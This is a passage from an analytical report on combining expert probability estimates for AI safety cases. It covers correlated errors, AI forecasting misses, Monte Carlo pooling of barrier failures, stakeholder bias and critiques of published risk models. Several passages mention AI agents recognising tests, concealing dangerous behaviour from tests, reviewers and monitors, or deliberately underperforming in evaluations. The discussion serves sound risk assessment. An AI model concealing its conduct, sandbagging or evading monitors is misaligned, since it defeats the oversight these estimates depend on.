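The same problem affects an average. Suppose n experts make errors of equal variance, σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of the error in their average is

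σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With m independent experts it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts,

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and derived limits on how precise the combined information can become. Five experts whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent experts.

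| Correlation of errors | 5 experts | 10 experts | 50 experts | Limit for any panel size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 50 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The limit exists because each expert's error combines a part that all the experts share with a part that is the expert's own. At r = 0.5, each part contributes half of the variance. Averaging more experts reduces the individual part but not the shared part, so no panel can be more accurate than the average of two independent experts.

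Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes an experiment in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine predicted its yearly advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.60. If their errors were equally correlated, the 13 were equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures are only a rough guide to r, the correlation between experts' errors, because accurate experts will agree by all being close to the truth.

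Experts' judgments are correlated because experts have similar training, see the same data and use the same methods. In Broomell and Budescu's model, correlation between the pieces of information is especially important. Suppose Ada relied entirely on one test report and Dora entirely on another. If the reports' findings had a correlation of 0.7, and neither woman added error of her own, their judgments would also have a correlation of 0.7. Giving them different documents would help less than it seems to, particularly if the same team had run both tests with the same software.

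A weaker expert with different information can therefore improve a panel's average more than another strong one. Broomell and Budescu cite a formula by Robin Hogarth for calculating this effect. Suppose one expert's judgments have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth. If we add an equally accurate expert whose judgments have a correlation of 0.8 with the first's, the average of their judgments has a correlation of 0.63 with the truth. If we instead add a less accurate expert, at 0.5, whose judgments have a correlation of only 0.3 with the first's, the average has a correlation of 0.68 with the truth.

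Discussion can make experts' judgments more dependent on one another. INSEAD Knowledge mentions research in which an articulate and assertive participant swayed colleagues so far that the group's decision reflected that person's preferences. Private answers given beforehand are usually more independent, which is one reason to keep them. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, found that adding experts and asking the same experts in more than one way could both improve accuracy, with diminishing returns to each. They studied judgments of how strongly two quantities are correlated, so the gain for failure probabilities could differ.

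An analyst can estimate r only from several questions whose true answers later become known, and the estimate will be imprecise if there are few questions. One panel's answers to a single question are not enough, because five similar answers could mean that the experts are all nearly right or that they have all made the same large mistake.

### Who happened to be invited

The spread of the experts' answers shows how much they disagree, whereas sampling error is how much the result would change if the organisers had invited five different people from the same field.

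Suppose a fifth of all qualified experts would answer 50%, because they believe a certain flaw exists, while the rest would average 7%. The average for the whole field is 15.6%. A randomly chosen panel of five has a 33% chance of including nobody who believes in the flaw, which gives a mean of about 7%. It has a 41% chance of including exactly one, which gives about 15.6%, and a 20% chance of including two, which gives about 24%. If the panel included no believers, its report would show fairly close agreement on a low figure, and readers could not tell that a fifth of the field strongly disagreed.

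A larger panel reduces this error. With 50 experts, chance variation in the share who believe in the flaw would typically move the mean by only about 2.4 percentage points. For five people, the standard formulas are nearly useless. The usual 95% confidence interval for the mean of 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 50% runs from −10% to 41%. Organisers also don't choose experts at random, and the people they know or employ may have similar views.

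### Errors that a whole field shares

Adding experts to a panel does not correct a mistake that everyone in the field makes. Forecasts of AI progress are the best-documented example. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In November and December 2025, it asked them for the best score any AI system would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

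One benchmark score is weak evidence. A reader commented under the institute's post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The size of the jump is also disputed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. Either figure is well above what the median expert expected for a year later.

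The same thing had happened on other benchmarks. After the 2022 tournament, the institute checked how much probability forecasters had given to results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
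| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups erred in the same direction each time. In the same tournament, they greatly overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply doubtful about new technology. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* also reports that participants in a separate forecasting contest underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications.

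Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, made the same mistake. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By his account, it had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He explains that AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. His judgment was reasonable, but many other forecasters had seen the same data and probably reasoned the same way, which led them all to answers that were too low.

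Not every group made this error. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most of whom it had recruited through social media and its newsletter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results. They predicted a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the actual best was 40.7%. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was too high, at 88% compared with an actual 80.9%. They were well short on Cybench, a set of professional-level hacking tasks, where they predicted 62% and the best score was 82%. These forecasters were mostly early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly. An analyst can't correct for shared error with a fixed adjustment, because the size and even the direction of the error depend on the group and the question.

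One of the AI Digest's questions was closer to a safety judgment. Forecasters estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high. The median forecast was 30%, and it happened. Epoch AI read the forecasters' explanations as showing that they had not expected models to give much useful help to people without expertise.

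An expert who underestimates what next year's agents can do will probably also underestimate how often those agents recognise a test or get past a reviewer, although forecasting a benchmark score is a different task from judging how often a safeguard fails. The underestimate may be smaller for safeguards that use AI, since the monitors could also improve faster than expected.

The experts' answers would not reveal an error they all shared. If the true odds of failure were twice what each of the five experts believed, the correct mean would be 23.1% instead of 15.6%, but the spread of their answers would be the same. The analyst can at least show how much a shared error would change the mean. If everyone's odds were three times too high, the corrected mean would be 7%, and if they were three times too low, it would be 28%. The factor of three is a judgment, and the analyst should explain it,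 ideally with the field's record on similar questions.

### Reporting the answers

The organisers should choose the pooling rule before they see any answers. Otherwise they could pick the median to get a low figure or the mean to get a high one. The analyst should then publish every expert's answer and range, without names if necessary, along with the pooled result. A leave-one-out check, which repeats the calculation with each expert removed in turn, shows how far the result depends on any one of them.

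| Answer left out | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 5% | 7.2% |
| 1% | 19.3% | 12.5% | 11.3% |
| 2% | 19.0% | 12.5% | 9.7% |
| 5% | 18.3% | 11% | 7.8% |
| 20% | 14.5% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 7.0% | 3.5% | 3.9% |

Removing the highest answer cuts the mean by more than half. The median ranges from 3.5% to 12.5% depending on who drops out, although it looks robust when only the highest answer changes. Under every rule, one person's absence can move the result across the regulator's 10% limit. The check can't reveal an error that all five experts share, or what an uninvited expert would have said. It also doesn't justify discarding the 50% answer, because the expert who gave it may be the only one who understood the system.

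The panel's reasons are the best guide to how much weight that answer deserves. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of explanations from LEAP's participants, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that people who broadly agreed on a forecast often disagreed deeply about why. A small panel can record its reasons in a page or two. Suppose the expert who answered 50% wrote that the monitoring system never sees code the agent writes through a certain plug-in. The developer could check that in an afternoon. If it is true, the other four experts should revise their answers. Otherwise, the fifth should.

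## Carrying uncertainty through the stages

Once every stage has a distribution, the analyst can calculate the total. The calculation differs for required claims and for barriers, but either total can be badly wrong if the analyst treats the parts as unrelated when the same unknown affects them all.

### Claims that must all hold

Suppose a safety case needs three claims to hold, and reviewers are 90% confident in each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies two rules from Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method. The product rule multiplies the confidences and gives 72.9%, which is correct if the claims are independent. The sum-of-doubts rule adds the three doubts of 10% and subtracts the sum from 100%, which gives a lower bound of 70%.

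The second rule does not assume that the claims are independent, because the chance that at least one claim is false cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. Confidence is exactly 70% if no two of the claims can be false together, and 90% if all three are false in the same circumstances. Both rules assume that the three claims imply the top-level claim. If the reviewers have a 5% doubt about that step, they should add it to the others, and the guaranteed confidence falls to 65%.

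The rules give similar answers when the doubts are small, and both require very high confidence in each part of an argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies them to a fragment of an argument that a model could not help cyberattackers. The fragment had seven parts, and 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each. With 95% confidence in each, the product rule would give about 70%. A case with 100 parts would need 99.95% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. With 99.5% in each, the product would be only 61%, and few experts can tell 99.5% from 99.95%.

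A developer can ease these demands by supporting a claim with several different arguments, any of which would be enough. SaferAI's researchers, in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, acknowledge the difficulty but believe that confidence intervals and Monte Carlo simulation still allow them to make top-level claims with high confidence. However, simulation cannot raise the combined confidence. If the mean confidence in each of three independent claims is 90%, the mean simulated confidence that all three are true will be 72.9%.

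### Barriers that must all fail

For the invented coding agent, the experts estimated each stage's failure probability given the earlier failures, so the analyst can multiply the three. If the probabilities were known exactly, one multiplication would be enough. Because each has a distribution, the analyst uses Monte Carlo simulation:

1. Draw one failure probability for each stage from that stage's distribution.
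2. Multiply the three values and record the product.
3. Repeat these steps many times, for example 10,000.
4. Average the products to get the overall probability of harm, and sort them to find the median and the percentiles.

For simplicity, this example gives all three stages Dora's distribution for the tests, Beta(3, 12), which has a mean of 20%. If the three draws are independent, the mean product is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The median is lower, at about 0.56%, because a few runs with high values at every stage raise the mean. The 90% range is about 0.09% to 2.3%.

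With 10,000 runs, chance typically moves the mean by about 0.008 percentage points. A million runs would make the mean more precise, but the 90% range would stay the same because it comes from the experts' uncertainty.

Combining alternative routes to harm takes more care because the routes can share steps. Suppose the reviewer has a 50% chance of accepting a dangerous agent, which would then have a separate 40% chance of causing harm through each of two products. Each route has a 20% chance of leading to harm. Treating the routes as independent gives a 36% chance that at least one does, but both depend on the same acceptance, so the correct figure is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), or 32%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* therefore recommends calculating shared steps once. It also treats routes differently if an attacker can try only one of them. In the earlier example, an attacker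 who could use both a deceptive email and a software vulnerability had a 58% chance of getting in. An attacker who had to choose one would have at most a 40% chance.

### One unknown behind several stages

Dora's estimates for the three stages may all depend on how well dangerous agents conceal what they do. If they are very good at it, the tests, the reviewer and the monitoring system will all perform badly. In the extreme case, this one unknown determines all three failure rates, so the analyst should draw a single value p and use it for every stage. The mean of p³ for Beta(3, 12) is

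(3 × 4 × 5) / (15 × 16 × 17) = 1.47%.

| | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | Chance that the total is above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent draws | 0.8% | 0.56% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| One draw for all three stages | 1.47% | 0.64% | 5.7% | 6.5% |

Each stage has the same distribution in both rows. The median barely changes, but a total above 5% becomes more than 20 times as likely because a single high draw now raises all three factors at once. If p is 40%, for example, the total is 0.4³, or 6.4%.

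Updating Dora's distribution after each failure also gives 1.47%. Her mean for the tests is 20%. If they miss one dangerous agent, Bayes' rule changes her distribution for the shared rate to Beta(4, 12), with a mean of 25%. If the reviewer then accepts the agent, the mean for the final stage rises to 5/17, or 29.4%. The product of the three means is 1.47%. The analyst should therefore ask how Dora reached her later answers. If she has already raised them because an earlier miss would lower her opinion of every safeguard, using one draw for all three stages would count the same effect twice.

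Shared uncertainty is different from a common cause of failure. Suppose two barriers are each known to fail in exactly 10% of cases. Both rely on the same logging service, which is down 5% of the time, and both fail whenever it is down. Otherwise they fail independently. Both then fail together in about 5.3% of cases, compared with 1% for two unrelated barriers. Giving one barrier its own logs would reduce this risk, but better estimates of the two rates would not. With shared uncertainty, by contrast, more evidence about concealment would help the analyst find the correct rate for every stage.

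Well-worded conditional questions can account for a common cause of failure. An expert who knows about the logging service should say that the second barrier has a 53% chance of failing when the first has failed. Multiplying this by the first barrier's 10% chance of failing gives the correct probability that both fail. If the expert is also unsure how often the service is down, that uncertainty affects both numbers, and the analyst still has to sample them jointly.

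*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends representing an identifiable influence shared by several stages, such as an attacker's skill, as their common parent. The computer first draws a value for the influence, then draws each stage's success probability given that value. If the analyst expects the stages to be related but can't identify the reason, a copula can link the draws without changing any stage's distribution. SaferAI left these more advanced methods out of its cyber models for simplicity.

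It identified one common cause that could outweigh everything else in such models. If evaluators don't try hard enough to bring out an AI model's abilities, or the AI model deliberately underperforms, every estimate that relies on its test scores will be too low. The same error could weaken all the claims in a safety case. Even using one draw for every stage can understate the chance of harm, which would be 20% in the three-stage example if any agent that got past the tests could also get past the reviewer and the safeguards.

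### Keeping each expert's answers together

Disagreement between experts can also link the stages. Suppose one expert puts the failure probability at 10% for each of two barriers, and another puts it at 50% for each. The first expert's answers imply a 1% chance that both barriers fail, and the second's imply 25%. If the two experts are equally likely to be right, the combined chance is 13%. An analyst who instead averages the experts' answers for each barrier first gets 30% for each, and so only a 9% chance that both fail.

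Pooling by stage ignores that the expert who worries about one barrier also worries about the other. Half of the simulated runs pair one expert's answer for the first barrier with the other expert's answer for the second, which neither expert believes. The effect grows with the number of stages. With three barriers and the same two experts, keeping each expert's answers together gives an overall failure probability of 6.3%, while pooling each stage separately gives 2.7%.

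Pooling by stage can also overestimate the chance of failure. If one expert answers 10% and 50%, and the other 50% and 10%, each puts the chance that both barriers fail at 5%. Pooling by stage still gives 9%, almost twice the figure they agree on.

The remedy is to choose one expert at random for each run and draw every stage from that expert's distributions. This requires every expert to answer every question. If Ada estimated only the tests and Emil only the safeguards, the analyst couldn't tell whether Ada's pessimism about the tests went with pessimism about the safeguards. Using one expert per run also doesn't account for uncertainty that affects all of that expert's estimates. If every expert gave the same Beta(3, 12) for all three stages, the mean product of the three probabilities would still be 0.8% with a separate draw for each stage and 1.47% with one draw shared by all three.

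### SaferAI's ransomware panel

SaferAI used this method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated how AI would change ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The attackers in the scenario are in the middle of a five-level scale that runs from amateurs to the most capable states. They break in through software exposed to the internet, steal data, encrypt the company's systems and demand a ransom.

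The model multiplies four factors to get the expected damage per year:

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The expected annual damage is $50 million. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, the damage would be about five times as high, so moderate increases in several factors can greatly increase the total.

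SaferAI's team first estimated the factors without AI, using incident reports and other public data, and an outside expert reviewed the estimates. To test the review, the team altered three of the 12 probabilities in a scenario and warned the reviewer that some might be false. He objected to all three. The largest change cut the attackers' chance of collecting the data they wanted from 90% to 25%, and he replied that this step would not be much of an obstacle. He found the other two altered figures only a little too high, even though the team had raised one of them from 50% to 85%. The test is limited evidence because it involved a single reviewer who had been warned.

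The panel had to estimate ten parts of the model, including the separate steps of an attack, at five levels of AI ability. Each expert therefore had to give 50 best guesses, each with a range, a stated confidence and a reason, and then revise them after a discussion led by superforecasters. To save time, SaferAI did not ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. A panel on the coding agent would need only three estimates from each expert for one version of the agent.

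SaferAI fitted beta distributions to the probabilities. It used PERT distributions for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, choosing endpoints to match each expert's range. In each run, the computer selected one of the nine experts with equal probability and drew every value from that expert's distributions.

SaferAI asked experts for the probability that each attack step would succeed, given success at the previous one. This is sufficient if an attacker can't reach a step without completing all the earlier ones. But attackers may take the steps in a different order, and they may repeat a method, such as moving between machines, several times in one attack. SaferAI asked for a single probability covering every use of a method, so experts had to guess how often an attacker would use it and how much easier each use would make the next.

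Under the experts' estimates, expected damage rose as AI became able to solve harder benchmark tasks. SaferAI calculated it for the best systems of October 2025 and for a hypothetical system that could solve even the hardest tasks SaferAI had chosen. At both levels, the distribution of total damage was so skewed that more than three-quarters of the simulated totals were below the mean. A reader who saw only the mean would not know that a minority of very high results had raised it so much. The upper tail also became heavier as the AI's assumed ability increased.

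The experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about the probabilities of success. One reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%, while the other quantities have no such limit. The experts also disagreed more about those quantities as the benchmark tasks became harder.

SaferAI checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation could indicate overconfidence, but the expert could also have good reasons to disagree with the group. One expert estimated that AI would reduce a factor to a third of its value without AI, and another gave identical answers at all five levels of ability. Both experts may have made mistakes, or the second may have thought the benchmark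 tasks were irrelevant. Since each expert supplied about a ninth of the runs, one misunderstanding could noticeably change the total.

The model leaves out the reactions SaferAI's critic had in mind. It does not link the number of attackers to the chance of success or cover defenders' responses in similar detail. SaferAI also assumed that attackers could get past any safeguards on the AI. The experts' ranges for damage describe uncertainty about the average attack, not how bad the worst attacks could be. SaferAI recommends modelling such extreme losses separately and advises against using its exact figures for decisions. It used language models instead of human experts in its other eight scenarios, so its only human estimates of how AI would change an entire attack come from the ransomware panel.

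### A narrow interval for loss of control

A preprint posted in June 2026 gives a median estimate of 12.8% for the chance that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval of only 11.3% to 14.4%. It uses a bow-tie analysis, named after the shape of its diagram. The diagram shows six threats on the left, each with barriers that could prevent a loss of control, and six consequences on the right, with barriers that could limit the harm.

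For each threat, the model multiplies a starting probability by the failure probabilities of the preventive barriers. For example, the threat that an AI improves itself beyond human control has a starting probability of 15% and three barriers with failure probabilities of 60%, 40% and 45%, which gives 1.6%. The model then adds the results for all six threats. Every input has a triangular distribution, and the simulation repeats the calculation 1,000 times with independent draws.

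The interval is so narrow largely because the inputs are drawn independently. In most runs, some inputs come out high and others low, so the differences mostly cancel. The total would be 4.3% with every input at the bottom of its range and 30% with every input at the top. These extremes would be very unlikely even if the inputs were related, but a smaller shared error could still take the total well outside the published interval. The preprint's sensitivity test varies only the six starting probabilities, moving them together, and produces totals from 8.2% to 17.9%.

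Some of the inputs should be related. Alignment techniques, for example, protect against three of the six threats, but the model treats them as three independent barriers. In a single run, they can work well against a deceptive AI and badly against one that improves itself. An analyst who wanted to represent doubt about these techniques in general would sample their quality once per run and use that value for all three threats.

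The interval also leaves out doubt about where the inputs came from. The preprint takes them from books, surveys and reports rather than from a panel questioned for this model, and its notes often say that a range is inferred, with no direct quotation to support it. It cites one set of expert estimates that runs from 10% to 80%, but the result leaves out most of that disagreement. The preprint treats the narrow interval as evidence of robustness, although it acknowledges that barriers could fail together.

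The preprint makes a more basic mistake when it reports an expected severity of 1.85 out of 10 if control is lost, and infers that mitigation would work in most scenarios. Its formula has already multiplied every consequence by the chance of losing control, so the low score mostly reflects the 87% chance that control is not lost. Experts can confuse conditional and unconditional probabilities in the same way when they answer a question about a single stage. If the chance of losing control is left out of the formula, the central inputs give a total of about 14, which is above the scale's maximum because the formula adds the severities of six consequences that can occur together.

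### The chance that the model is wrong

Even a simulation with carefully linked draws assumes that the analyst has identified the right stages. Suppose the three-stage model gives a 0.8% chance of harm from an agent with the dangerous property. The analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is seriously wrong, perhaps because it omits a route to harm, and that the chance of harm would then be 20%. The overall chance is

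0.95 × 0.8% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.76%.

More than half of this comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made a similar argument about very small risks, such as a disaster caused by a particle collider. If the calculated risk is much smaller than the chance that the calculation is wrong, the possible error matters more than the calculated figure.

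The 5% and the 20% are also judgements, so the analyst should show how the result changes with them. If the chance of a serious error is 10% instead of 5%, the total rises to 2.7%. Past errors, such as the sevenfold gap in the cyber model of Anterola and colleagues, can give some guidance. SaferAI has no similar check for its ransomware total.

Some models allow for omitted causes with a "leak", the probability that an event occurs even if none of the listed causes does. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges the importance of this term but sets it to zero for simplicity. A leak can cover a missing route to harm, but it would not correct an error in how the model combines the routes it includes.

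Testing can provide evidence about one kind of omission, the types of failure that testers have not yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session will reveal a new type. The method builds on the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations. If testers run 1,000 sessions and see six types of failure exactly once each, the estimated chance of a new type in the next session is 0.6%.

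An ordinary bound can become unreliable if the developer checks it repeatedly and stops testing as soon as the result looks good. Li and colleagues designed a bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it. On records of real coding agents, it was tighter than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated checks. Developers can also adjust it for a known difference between the tasks used in testing and those the system performs in use.

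The method still needs someone to recognise a failure and decide whether it is new. If reviewers can't detect the vulnerabilities that an agent inserts, the bound won't include them. An agent that behaves well only during tests would also make the bound too low. Even at a 0.1% chance per session, a million sessions a year would produce about 1,000 with a new type of failure if testers' knowledge stayed the same. The bound can help an analyst judge whether important failures are missing from the model, but it can't replace the 5% allowance for model error.

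### The dispute over quantified confidence

Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, described earlier, show that a method can produce a precise confidence figure from a poor argument. Graydon and Holloway also objected to the amount of work involved, since an assurance case can contain hundreds of claims and pieces of evidence. They found "no empirical evidence of scalability" in the proposals they studied.

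Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, reply to this second objection. They estimated how long it would take to assess an argument with about 350 parts, a typical size among the published cases they examined. Their own method, Certus, would take about 13 hours. A method that uses Bayesian networks would take 14, and one based on Dempster–Shafer theory, which records a judgement and the confidence in it separately, would take 26. If these figures are roughly right, a developer that is spending months on a safety case has time for any of the three.

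The estimates depend heavily on an assumption that each judgement about evidence takes five minutes. The typical case has about 130 pieces of evidence, and judging them takes 11 of the 13 hours estimated for Certus. If each judgement took half an hour, one reviewer would need about 68 hours and a panel of five would need 340. Diemert and Weber also assume that software can supply sensible defaults for four-fifths of the steps in the argument. Without those defaults, the worst case for Certus involves more than 10,000 decisions. Nobody in the study timed reviewers at work, so these figures are forecasts. They also don't address the objection that the final number may be wrong.

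*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) addresses how confidence moves through an argument. It uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With the paper's usual settings, eight observations for a claim and none against it give 80% belief, 0% disbelief and 20% uncertainty, which corresponds to Beta(9, 1). Reviewers choose a rule for each connection in the argument. If two sources report different sets of eight observations, one rule adds them and lowers uncertainty to about 11%. If both sources report the same eight, another rule averages them and leaves uncertainty at 20%.

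Herd and colleagues also require a separate judgement of how strongly each piece of support justifies the conclusion. That judgement would expose a case where test results are excellent but the tests measure the wrong thing. Their method makes it harder to hide double-counting or a weak step, but reviewers still have to notice the problem and choose the right rule. They demonstrate the method on a simple example, the kind of evidence that Graydon and Holloway had already found insufficient.

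Supporters of quantification also argue that numbers expose disagreements. SaferAI hopes that publishing exact estimates will let critics identify the step they dispute, and that large predicted increases in attacks can later be compared with what happened. This defence is more convincing for frequent cyberattacks than for rare catastrophes, because a few years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence for or against an estimate.

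According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that developers who want to justify a numerical risk argue for the number within the safety case. RobotCorp's team has not yet done this for its limit of 1 in 10,000, and a separate confidence score for the whole argument would not show how to derive that number.

The team that tried the product and sum-of-doubts rules found credible numbers very hard to obtain, but still recommended such assessments because the work improves the safety case. Reviewers have to look for doubts and decide which matter most. They could gain much of that benefit by listing and ranking the doubts without calculating a total.

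## Panels weighted toward people with a stake

Many of the people who know AI safeguards best are stakeholders, meaning that the panel's conclusions help or harm their finances, their reputation or a cause they support. Panel members with similar stakes may all err in the same direction, although having a stake doesn't necessarily make someone's estimate wrong. The spread of their answers would not reveal this shared bias, and a simulation that used those answers would carry the bias into its results.

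### Shading, sincere belief and selection

An engineer who believes that a stage fails 20% of the time may report 10% because a low figure would help her employer. A colleague may honestly believe 10% because, in his job, he has watched the safeguard work for two years and has never had to attack it. Selection can skew a panel even if every member answers candidly, because the organisers may invite mostly people with low estimates, or people with high estimates may decline.

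All three can affect any group, and often in either direction.

| Group | Shading | Sincere belief | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' staff | A low answer helps the release go ahead | They see the safeguards work every day | The developer decides who attends, and worried staff may have left |
| Paid evaluators | A low answer pleases the client, and a high one creates demand for more testing | They trust the kinds of test they know how to run | Developers choose which evaluators to hire |
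| Safety advocates | A high answer supports their cause | They have spent years thinking about failures | People who expect disaster are more likely to join the field |
| Rivals | A high answer delays a competitor, and a low one protects similar safeguards of their own | They assume that other firms' systems share their own systems' faults | They accept when the outcome affects their business |
| Officials | A high answer avoids blame for an accident, and a low one suits a government that wants growth | They hear about incidents more than about uneventful use | Agencies appoint people who accept their policy |

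People who call for stricter scrutiny can have a stake too. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that outside auditors examine leading AI companies far more thoroughly. Several contributors work for organisations such as Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which assess AI models and could gain work and influence if companies followed the advice. The advice may still be right, but a panel's organisers should record such interests just as they would a developer's.

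The remedy for a skewed panel depends on the cause of the skew. An engineer who deliberately shades her estimate might give her honest one in private. Asking in private won't change the answer of a colleague who believes the skewed estimate. If the skew comes from how the panel was selected, the organisers need different people.

### Three interested members out of five

Suppose that, for the invented coding agent, a disinterested expert would put the chance of failure at 20% for each of the three stages. The chance of harm from an agent with the dangerous property would again be 0.8%. On a panel of five, two members answer 20%. The other three understate the odds of failure fourfold, at 1 to 16 instead of 1 to 4, and so answer 5.9%.

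The mean for each stage falls to 11.5% and the median to 5.9%. Over three stages, the product of the means is about 5 times too low and that of the medians about 39 times. The table also shows the opposite case, in which three members overstate the odds fourfold and answer 50%.

| Method | Stage, if three understate | Total, if three understate | Stage, if three overstate | Total, if three overstate |
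|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.5% | 0.15%, 5 times too low | 38% | 5.5%, 7 times too high |
| Median | 5.9% | 0.02%, 39 times too low | 50% | 12.5%, 16 times too high |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.8% | 0.09%, 8 times too low | 36.5% | 4.9%, 6 times too high |
| Mean of each expert's own total | – | 0.33%, 2.4 times too low | – | 7.8%, 10 times too high |

The median does worst in both directions because the interested members are the majority. If only two of the five were interested, the median would be exactly right, while the product of the means would still be 2.7 times too low when those two understated the odds. The median therefore protects a panel well against an interested minority, but giving one more seat to an interested member can turn a correct total into one that is wrong by a factor of 39.

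The method recommended earlier for preserving links between stages, keeping each expert's answers together, limits the error when the panel members with a stake understate the risk. Almost all of the 0.33% total then comes from the two disinterested experts. When the members with a stake overstate the risk, their high answers dominate the average and the total is ten times too high. No rule in the table protects against both kinds of skew.

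On a real panel, an analyst could not simply reverse the distortion, because nobody would know what people without a stake would have answered or how far the stake had shifted the estimates. The two members who answered 20% could also be the ones who are wrong.

### Evidence from lawsuits, medicine and AI forecasts

Experiments show that a stake can change what people honestly believe. In a 1995 study by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, students negotiated the settlement of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Before negotiating, each student privately predicted what a judge would award and could earn a bonus for being close. Among students who learned their side before reading the case file, plaintiffs predicted about $18,500 more than defendants. The gap was only about $7,000 among students who read the file first.

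The students had nothing to gain by misstating a private prediction, so most of the gap probably reflected what they believed. The effect of the order also suggests that people read evidence differently once they have taken a side. A developer's engineer has usually taken a side long before reading the test report, and so has a campaigner who has spent years warning about the developer. But the students were playing a role for an afternoon, so the effect may be a different size in experts judging their own work.

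Henry Stelfox and colleagues examined what doctors and researchers had written during a dispute in the 1990s over the safety of calcium-channel blockers, a type of heart drug. Among authors who supported the drugs, 96% had financial ties to the drugs' manufacturers, compared with 60% of neutral authors and 37% of critics. The study can't show whether the money changed anyone's mind, since companies may have preferred to fund people who already agreed with them. Either way, a panel of the manufacturers' advisers would have leaned towards calling the drugs safe.

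In forecasts about AI, people closest to the subject have sometimes given the higher estimates. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest with 169 experts and superforecasters, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Their odds differ by a factor of about eight, twice the shift in the invented panel. The participants spent months exchanging arguments and could win prizes for persuading one another, but this barely narrowed the gap.

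Some of the difference may come from selection. About 42% of the tournament's experts, but only 9% of its superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup, and many people in that movement regard AI as a grave danger. Better knowledge of AI could also explain some of the difference, but accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions had almost no relation to people's estimates of long-term risk. The gap shows how much a panel's result can depend on whom the organisers invite, but not which group is right.

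The Delphi study of 272 experts described earlier, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, has a similar problem on a larger scale. Someone who agrees to spend three rounds judging 24 AI risks probably takes those risks seriously. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval reflects chance variation among people like those who took part, but not the possibility that people who declined, or never heard of the study, would have answered differently.

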